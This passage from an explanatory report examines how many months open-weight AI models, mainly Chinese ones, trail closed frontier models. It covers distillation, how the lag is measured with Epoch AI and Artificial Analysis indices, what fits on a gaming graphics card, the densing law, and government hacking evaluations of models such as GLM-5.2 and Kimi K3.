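DeepSeek says it trained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. To show that reinforcement learning works without such help, DeepSeek applied it to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from August 2024, before o1 existed. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's finished version. This is decent evidence that the method works by itself, but it doesn't rule out that DeepSeek also used outputs from American models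 for R1.

China's commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless and described distillation as common practice, including in the United States, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate and widely used, but objects to competitors using its models through fake accounts and against its terms. In July, Chinese officials had told American officials that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments.

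### Main cause or one factor?

People still dispute how much the Chinese companies gained from this. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. In a Reuters story carried by NDTV, *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

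More than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents reviewed by Reuters leave little doubt that distillation is common. By November 2024, two months after o1's release, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had used about 5,000 selected o1 answers to help train a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. They warned that relying on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

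DeepSeek's experiments partly support both sides. They show that training a small model on a modest amount of a stronger model's text can improve it more than a long run of reinforcement learning. But every distilled model in the table scored below R1 on every test, and DeepSeek had to train R1 before it could distill it into smaller models. If Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving is right, distillation could help Chinese developers more than any other single factor and still not fully explain how close they are to the leading labs.

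The answer probably also differs by company. The evidence of heavy use of American models' outputs is strongest for MiniMax, which Anthropic caught while MiniMax was still training its model, and weakest for the original R1. A developer could answer the question for its own models by training one twice, with and without those outputs, and publishing both sets of scores.

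## How many months the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones

Published methods and distillation help later developers catch up, but estimates of their lag vary widely. In 2026, most estimates from public tests put the best open-weight models two to six months behind the best closed ones. On tests whose questions developers cannot see, the lag looks more like eight to ten months. Some of this disagreement is about how good the models are, and some comes from different ways of counting the lag.

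### How to measure a lag

The basic method is to take an open-weight model's score, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the days between the two releases.

For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. Epoch AI gave it a score of 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored slightly lower, at 150.0. The first closed model to pass 151.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025 with a score of 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore 153 days behind, or about five months.

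Any figure for the lag goes out of date quickly, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and then it drops. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind the same model on 3 December.

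### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over several years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones get nearly all of it right. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by putting dozens of benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the statistics behind it. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows this formula:

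score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3. A model with an ability of 2 scores 50%, one with 2.5 scores 82%, one with 3 scores 95% and one with 3.5 scores 99%. The first 0.5 increase in ability adds 32 percentage points and the last adds only 4, so a big difference in ability is easy to miss when models score near 100%.

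The models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties are both unknown, so a program estimates them together. It starts them all at zero, predicts every score, and adjusts the estimates until the predictions match the real scores as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The ability estimates of two models can be compared even if the models were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as enough other models were tested on both models' benchmarks.

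Only the differences between these numbers matter, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. The published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. To make the scale easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues compared it with how long the tasks a model can complete would take a person. By their formula, a model that scores 8 points higher on the published index can complete tasks roughly three and a half times as long, though they fitted the formula to models from 2025 and earlier.

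A single number also leaves out differences in what models are good at. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models did the reverse. An open-weight model can match a closed one on the index and still be well behind it at a particular kind of work.

### Why 8 points can mean four months or seven

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since the start of 2023. For the first five months of 2026 the average was four months, or 8 points.

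These figures look inconsistent. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, 8 points would take nearly seven months:

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

Most of the difference comes from the rule for when a model has caught up. A model's score depends partly on which benchmark results are available, so Epoch AI draws many random samples of the results, repeating some and leaving out others, and recalculates the index for each sample. If the open-weight model beats a closed one in at least 5% of the samples, it counts as having caught up. Epoch AI then counts the days since the best closed model was last weak enough for the open-weight model to meet this standard.

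This rule can count an open-weight model as level with a closed model that scored higher. Kimi K2.6 scored 1.9 points below Gemini 3 Pro and 2.1 points below GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. It would count as level with GPT-5.2 if it scored higher in just one out of every twenty samples. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's main score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six. Under the more lenient rule, noisier data would also produce a shorter lag, even if the models themselves were unchanged.

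The remaining difference between six and seven months is within the margin of error. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, which is six to nine months at 14 points a year. The frontier also advances in jumps, so dividing the gap by an average rate gives only a rough answer. Four months is the better estimate of when an open-weight model becomes hard to tell apart from the closed one, and six months is the better estimate of when it matches it.

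### Other estimates

Raschka used the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models by about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six. Ergo scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached in June, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

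An earlier calculation from Artificial Analysis scores gave a similar result. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model, 3.4 months behind the best closed models. Only 23 of the 324 open-weight models in the data beat all earlier open-weight models when they came out, so nearly all releases leave the lag unchanged.

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated the lag at 4.4 months using the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and the growth rates it reports are hard to believe. It calculated that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would take the lead within about 15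 months, which is unlikely because their developers have far less computing power and partly rely on copying.

Open-weight models tend to lag further behind on less familiar tests. Epoch AI tested whether models could reason about 60 photographs of partly built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind, similar to their lag in hacking ability.

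An independent 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models were about four to six months behind the best closed ones on the nine public benchmarks, but eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions are not available online.

### Tuning to public tests

The most likely reason for that contrast is that developers of open-weight models train more heavily for public benchmarks. They can do this without cheating by building practice tasks that closely resemble the test. Epoch AI thinks this makes its four-month estimate too low.

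In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its main index, and the results showed how much the choice of tests can matter. On the old version, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, according to Willison, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The new version gave 60% of its weight to tests with private questions or answers. Claude Opus 5.5 still scored 58 but Kimi fell to 46, so the gap grew from 3 points to 12 even though neither model had changed.

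Artificial Analysis changed the subjects it tested as well as the secrecy of the questions. It added a test of scientific work, for example, and dropped one of reading long documents, so Kimi may simply be weaker at some of the new tasks. To separate the two explanations, someone would need to write new private questions as similar as possible to those in an existing public benchmark, then compare how far each model's score falls.

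Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. OpenAI has also had access to part of FrontierMath, a private set of difficult mathematics problems, which could make closed models look better than they are.

Developers' own comparisons tend to be the most flattering. In Moonshot's published results, Kimi K3 generally beat Claude Opus 4.8 but lost to Claude Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Fable 5 came out only 37 days before Kimi K3. On Epoch AI's index, the first closed model to reach Kimi K3's score was GPT-5.4 Pro, released 133 days before Kimi K3.

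Even independent tests can miss what users care about. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that Kimi K3 could score higher than Claude Fable 5 on tests they had chosen themselves. They still preferred Fable for their daily work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm, partly because Anthropic had built better software around it.

### Small differences in score, large differences in time

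Closed developers release models in bursts, so a tiny difference in score can change the lag by weeks. In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored less than 0.2 points above GPT-4o on Epoch AI's index, so the first closed model to reach its score was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 33 days before Llama. Raschka's calculation gives a lag of 71 days, which is the gap between the releases of GPT-4o and Llama.

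The results for DeepSeek-R1 differ even more. Epoch AI's index matches it with the full version of o1 and gives a lag of 34 days, while Raschka's calculation matches it with the preview version and gives 130 days.

The lag also depends on which versions of a closed model count. The 133-day figure counts from GPT-5.4 Pro, the strongest version of GPT-5.4. Without the Pro versions, the first closed model to reach Kimi K3's score on Epoch AI's index would be GPT-5.5, and the lag would fall to 84 days.

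Tests that are too easy or too hard make such matches less reliable. On an easy test, the best closed model and an open-weight follower may both score 98%, so the follower seems to have caught up. On a hard one, older models all score close to zero, and luck largely determines their order. yaroslavvb scored models from 2023 and 2024 on tests chosen for 2026, and warns that the oldest results are noisy. That calculation put DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, 9.8 months behind. Epoch AI's index, which includes easier tests, puts it 105 days (about 3.5 months) behind.

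The analysis of 17 benchmarks finds longer lags partly because it measures them differently. It sets target scores on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures how long open-weight models took to reach each one after closed models did. If a new open-weight model jumps from 30% to 50%, it passes four targets at once, and closed models may have passed the lowest of them long before. The average then includes some old gaps as well as the most recent one. This method cannot explain why private benchmarks gave longer lags than public ones, because the analysis used it for both.

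### Release dates and finished models

All these estimates start from release dates, which can come long after a developer finishes a model, as with DeepMind's Gopher. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They estimate a 114-day delay for Claude Fable 5, assuming that Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026.

Suppose a closed developer waits four months to release a finished model and an open-weight developer waits one. If the open model comes out four months after the closed one, it was finished seven months after the closed one was. The seven-month gap is more useful for comparing the developers' technical skill, but the release dates matter more to the public, who cannot use either model until it is released.

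Developers sometimes sell access to an open-weight model before they publish its weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro about two weeks ahead, and counting from the start of the paid service would cut the model's lag at release from 64 days to about 50. Raschka counts from the publication of the weights, which makes more sense for measuring what people can run and modify without the developer's permission.

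### Has the gap changed since 2023?

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open-weight models are catching up about twice as fast with each new generation. They divide recent history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first important closed model of each. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the preview version of o1 and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers chose as the start of the agent era.

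Three eras are not much to base a trend on, and where each one starts is a matter of judgement. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their own tests, and open-weight models took six months to match it. Starting the third era with GPT-5.2 would make the improvement much smaller. The result also depends on the choice of tests. On another set of tasks, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* found that open-weight models had still not matched o1 after 11 months.

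It is also possible to start with a closed model and count how long people had to wait for an open-weight model with the same score. This is more useful to anyone preparing for a dangerous ability to spread. The scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026 give these waits:

| Closed model | Released | First open-weight model to reach its score | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B | 16 months |
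| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 2 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Phi-4 | 6 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 7 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Kimi K3 | 8 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5 months |

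GPT-4o was only slightly better than GPT-4, so the same Llama model passed both and the wait for GPT-4o was short. Waits fell sharply after GPT-4, then lengthened for the closed models of late 2024 and 2025. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found the same pattern: the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and grew afterwards.

The five-month wait for GPT-5.3 Codex may not mean that waits are getting shorter again. The table can only include closed models that an open-weight model has already matched, so recent releases appear in it only if their wait was short. GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, is left out because no open-weight model in the data had reached its score by the end of August.

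Most of these waits are longer than four months because each ends only when an open-weight model scores at least as high as the closed one, with no allowance for error. The waits also include the time before the next strong open-weight release. Kimi K3 was much better than earlier open-weight models, so it passed several closed models of different ages on the same day. On Epoch AI's index, its release cut the gap to the best closed model from about 10 points to 5.

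The gap was large in 2023, small around the start of 2025, and has since moved up and down, so the evidence does not support a steady trend in either direction. But the same lag now represents a larger difference in ability. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by about 6 points a year on Epoch AI's index, or 2 points every four months. At the current rate, it rises by nearly 5 points every four months.

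The lag shifted again in autumn 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published it, but Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2. By late November, Fable 5.2 scored 65 to Kimi's 47 on Artificial Analysis's main index, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article suggests that the lag could grow to nine months as Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and find it harder to distil American models. A single strong release like Kimi K3 could prove that forecast wrong.

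## What fits on one gaming graphics card

Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the best closed models by only a few months, but it needs a server to run. A model for a home computer has to be nearly a hundred times smaller. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models that could fit on a single top gaming card, then Nvidia's RTX 5090, trailed the best models of any kind by 6 to 12 months on average.

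| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Several benchmarks combined | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers people prefer | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI drew a straight line through each group's best scores over time and averaged the distance between the two lines. Comparing individual models gives similar figures. EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025. In Epoch AI's data, the first closed model to do at least as well was o1, seven months earlier.

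The index includes both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so the similar results on those three measures are not fully independent. The lag is longest on LM Arena, but small models were catching up there, gaining 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80. All four figures may make small models look better than they are, because of the tuning to benchmarks that Epoch AI warns about.

### How much memory a model needs

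To run at full speed, a model has to fit in the card's memory. The size of its weights is easy to work out:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 GB at 16 bits per parameter, nearly twice the memory of an RTX 5090. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits, which is called quantisation, cuts this to 15 GB. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters still need 1.4 TB at 4 bits, or the memory of 44 of these cards. Real files are slightly bigger than these figures, and Epoch AI allows 0.54 bytes per parameter at 4 bits rather than 0.5.

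The text takes up memory too. As a model reads, it stores some numbers for every token, so that it does not have to process the whole text again before writing each new word. Epoch AI estimates that this store, the key-value cache, needs 6.6 GiB for 8,000 tokens in a typical design (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB). It allows another 2 GiB for the software. On the RTX 4090, the previous top card, a model with 27 billion parameters would need:

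13.6 (weights) + 6.6 (cache) + 2.0 (software) = 22.2 GiB

The 4090 has 22.4 GiB of memory, so Epoch AI set its model size limit at 28 billion parameters for the period when that was the best card. It raised the limit to 40 billion once the 5090 replaced the 4090.

Long texts lower these limits. Some reasoning models average 20,000 tokens per answer, and the cache then takes about 15 GiB. On an RTX 5090, that leaves room for about 25 billion parameters instead of 40 billion. At the same rate, the 256,000 tokens that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B accepts would need about 200 GiB of cache.

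Newer designs use much less memory for the cache. According to Qwen's description of Qwen3.6-27B, 24 attention heads (the parts that draw on earlier text) share four sets of stored numbers, which makes that part of the cache a sixth of the size it would be if each head had its own set. The model also uses linear attention, which keeps a summary of fixed size however long the text gets.

### Have small models kept up?

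Epoch AI repeated its conclusion in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), adding that any frontier ability would probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. Results from the first eight months of 2026 supported this. In April, eight months after GPT-5's release, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported that Qwen3.5 27B had matched GPT-5 at its medium effort setting.

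In August, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model had matched GPT-5.6 Luna and come within a point of GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters. yaroslavvb had calculated that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, the first closed model to reach its score. Qwen3.8 27B came out two months after GLM-5.2, so it was probably between five and six months behind the closed models, or a little more, since one of them may have reached its slightly lower score before GPT-5.4.

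The October revision of the index hurt Qwen far more than Kimi:

| Model | Older index | Revised index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 52 | 20 |

A score of 20 is still good for a small model, since Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives a median of 11 for open-weight models with 4 to 40 billion parameters. But the gap between Qwen and Claude Opus 5.5 grew from 6 points to 38 on the revised index, whose nine tests include long jobs at a command line, work with business software, factual recall and difficult physics. As with Kimi, tuning to the older tests may or may not be the cause, but Qwen's older score was a poor guide to how it would handle unfamiliar work.

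The result is less dramatic on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, where the best small models, Nanbeige4.3-33B and Qwen3.8 27B, score 306 and 303. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 became the first closed model to reach 323, so closed models had passed 306 by then. That puts the best small models at least six months behind at the start of December, which is still consistent with Epoch AI's original range.

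### How developers get more out of small models

Better hardware explains little of this progress. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) compares the best open-weight models that would run on Apple's most expensive laptop, whose memory stayed at 128 GB from May 2024 to May 2026. Over those two years, the best score on one version of the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 to 47.

Developers now train small models on far more text than before. The Chinchilla research recommended about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, which gives the best model for a fixed training budget. But a developer who expects millions of people to run a model may prefer to spend more on training to get a smaller model. In Epoch AI's data, the ratio rose from 29 tokens per parameter for Llama 2-70B in 2023 to 554 for Qwen2.5-32B in 2024. Across open-weight models, it about tripled each year after 2022.

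A model small enough to run on one gaming graphics card can still take a lot of computation to train. Qwen2.5-32B fits on such a card, but training it took about 11 times as much computation as training GPT-3.

Distillation also helps, as DeepSeek showed when it trained small models on R1's answers. Reinforcement learning helps too, though models trained to reason get some of their ability from taking longer to answer. Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the older index with reasoning on and 37 with it off, but it wrote four times as many tokens with reasoning on.

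Quantisation lets a bigger model fit on the same card. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* estimates that 4-bit weights usually lower a model's score on the index by 1 to 3 points. Artificial Analysis tests full-precision versions, so a home user gets a slightly worse model than the published score implies. One programmer reduced DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, to 80.8 GB by rounding most of its weights to about 2 bits. At that size, it fits on the laptop but not on a gaming card.

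Many recent models use a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the model into parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses 3 billion for each token, hence the "A3B". This makes it much faster than a similar model that uses all 35 billion, because the computer reads fewer weights from memory.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, but the file must contain all of them because any part might be needed for the next token. On a gaming card, where memory is the main limit, an ordinary "dense" model can be the better choice. The dense Qwen3.6 27B takes up 15 GB at 4 bits and scored 46 on the older index, while the 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts version takes up 19 GB and scored 43.

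### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to put a number on all these improvements together. They define a model's density as:

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a standard reference model would need to get the same score. Density is that count divided by the model's actual parameter count. Gemma-2-9B has a density of about 3, so it performs like a reference model with about 27 billion parameters. The first Llama model, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1.

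To find the effective size, the researchers trained a series of small reference models and fitted this formula to their error on the test answers:

L = a × N^(−α) + b × D^(−β)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. They then fitted an S-shaped curve linking error to test scores, using better-trained models. With both curves, they could convert any model's score into an error, and that error into the size of the reference model that would produce it. They assumed the reference model had trained on one trillion tokens.

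They did this for 29 open-weight models on five benchmarks of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. The highest density to date doubled about every 3.3 months. A later version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covered 51 models and found a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls by a factor of about 11 each year. A model with 30 billion parameters would then match Kimi K3 by mid-2028.

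The method has serious weaknesses. The largest reference model in the 2024 paper had only 0.8 billion parameters, so effective sizes in the tens of billions are long extrapolations. The method also fixes D, the number of training tokens, at one trillion, so the second half of the formula sets a minimum error that no reference model can get below, however large it is. Qwen2.5-32B trained on 18 trillion tokens, and as models like it approach that minimum, a slight improvement in score can produce an enormous increase in effective size.

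Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers had included material resembling the tests in their training data, which would inflate their models' measured density. They tested only base models, which have not gone through post-training, so the law does not directly cover the reasoning models that people now run at home.

Of the models they examined that developers had made by shrinking or distilling a larger one, only Gemma-2-9B had more ability per parameter than its original, whereas DeepSeek compared its distilled model with another of the same size. Distillation can therefore still be the best way to train a small model, even if the result has less ability per parameter than the larger one.

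Osman predicts in *The Desktop Frontier* (2026) that a single RTX 5090 will run a model as good as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, which is close to what the law implies. Qwen3.8 27B had almost matched GLM-5.2 on the older Artificial Analysis index by August 2026. Given Qwen's score on the revised index, this result is probably better evidence of the older tests' limits than of progress a year ahead of schedule.

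### Hacking and programming tests

In a spring 2026 test of ten hacking scenarios, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B outperformed Alibaba's much larger previous model. Ten scenarios are too few to show how much better it was, but the result suggests that ability doesn't depend mainly on the number of parameters.

Programming results from the same period are closer. SWE-bench Verified measures how well models fix real bugs in open-source software. By Qwen's own figures, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 73.4%, a little below the 76.2% of the previous generation's 397-billion-parameter model. The dense Qwen3.6-27B beat both with 77.2%, and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 80.9%. In Alibaba Cloud's comparison, Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B scored 17.4%. Alibaba was testing a competitor's model, so the exact figure is somewhat suspect, but such a wide gap suggests that training greatly affects how well models of similar size perform.

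### Where small models still fail

Small models' clearest weakness is recalling rare facts, and better training may not fix it. A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but it has to store or look up the year a particular museum was founded. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites estimates that models can store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 30 billion parameters could hold at most 7.5 to 15 GB of facts, and the limit for Kimi K3 would be more than 90 times as high.

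Li tested this with about 1,300 questions, ranging from well-known facts to the research topics of obscure computer scientists. If knowledge followed the densing law, accuracy at a given size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open-weight models, Li found a rise of 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero. For mixture-of-experts models, total size predicted knowledge better than active size.

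Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which may exaggerate how closely knowledge tracks model size. But Artificial Analysis found the same weakness with a different test, AA-Omniscience, where a score below zero means more wrong answers than right ones. Qwen3.5 27B scored −42, the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored −30, and GPT-5 scored −10.

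A search tool can supply many missing facts, but it helps less when a model doesn't realise it needs to search. The low scores on AA-Omniscience come partly from models giving a wrong answer when they could have said they didn't know. In a long job, one invented file name or command can spoil everything that follows.

Long jobs are also slow and need a lot of memory. On the revised index, Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.8 27B took about 29 minutes per task on rented data-centre hardware. It read 77 tokens for every one it wrote, mostly because an agent has to keep rereading its earlier work. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that models on Apple's laptops write 30 to 50% more slowly once the text passes about 10,000 tokens. Breaking into a network can also take many steps, so a small model that does well on short security questions may still lose track partway through an attack.

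## Government and independent tests of downloadable models' hacking ability

The British and American governments each have an institute that tests how well AI models can hack. In 2026 both examined the strongest open-weight models and mostly found them four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The gap was smallest on short, self-contained tasks and larger on long attacks and on writing complete exploits.

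### The UK's 70 tasks and simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave AISI's first public estimate of the lag. It covers two models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out that June.

Part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a vulnerability, attacking a website or working out what a compiled program does. AISI sorted them by the experience a person would need:

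| Level | Typical background | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical work, little security knowledge | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at each task and could use 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag behind closed models had been six to ten months.

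AISI also ran the models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practice attacks. The range it describes in most detail, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the attacker first scouts the network and attacks a web application, then steals passwords, spreads to other machines, tampers with the company's software supply chain and copies out data. Later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge.

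Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2, got about as far. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking even when new, so V4-Pro's lag on this test was more than seven months.

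The open-weight models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

AISI's ranges have no active defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so finishing one does not mean that a model could break into a well-run company. This makes every model's results look more alarming, but it doesn't clearly bias the estimate of how far open-weight models lag. However, AISI made little effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so their true lag may be somewhat shorter than measured. The evidence that the lag has narrowed since 2025 is fairly thin because it rests on only two new models.

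### ExploitBench and the joint test of Kimi K3

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 at about the same time. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found, as AISI did, that the model was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. In general ability, GLM-5.2 was closer to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Epoch AI finds a longer lag in hacking than in general ability, so which lag is longer seems to depend on the choice of tests.

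CAISI combines its test results using the same kind of formula as Epoch AI's index, but leaves out the slope because it assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point increase in ability multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance of success to 91%.

The combined score conceals a large difference between two types of test:

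| Model | Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Writing exploits (ExploitBench) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.4% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5% | 40.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 65.6% | 57.2% |

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and offered it only to vetted organisations. GLM-5.2 scored 60% as high as Mythos Preview on the puzzles, but only 37% as high on ExploitBench.

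ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the vulnerability, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The model's score is the share of checkpoints it reaches, which range from crashing V8 to running any code the attacker likes on the target (arbitrary code execution).

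Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it together before the weights came out. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's own report had GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, so differences of two or three points mean little. But all of Kimi K3's credit came from partial exploits. It achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 samples, while the leading models achieved it on 20 on average.

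Kimi also did better than GLM-5.2 on "The Last Ones", reaching step 17 on average instead of step 11. The best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in.

Four publicly released closed models had already completed the range, the two most reliable in six and seven of ten attempts. Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in April, completed it in three of ten, according to Smith in *Claude Mythos Scores 73% on Expert CTF, Completes Full 32-Step Network Attack*. Kimi K3 came out 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the lag was just over three months if one complete attack counts as catching up. With ten attempts each, luck could easily explain the difference between Kimi K3's one success and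 Mythos Preview's three, but probably not the difference between Kimi K3's one and the most reliable model's seven.

### GLM-5.3 and the jump in exploit writing

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. In July it was unclear whether open-weight models would make similar jumps. The next test was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August after two weeks of extra safety checks.

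Z.ai had not trained a new base model. It said in its announcement that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). As with DeepSeek's V3-Base, another developer with enough chips and suitable training tasks could have started from GLM-5.2's public weights and tried something similar.

Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's own comparison with Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model at the time:

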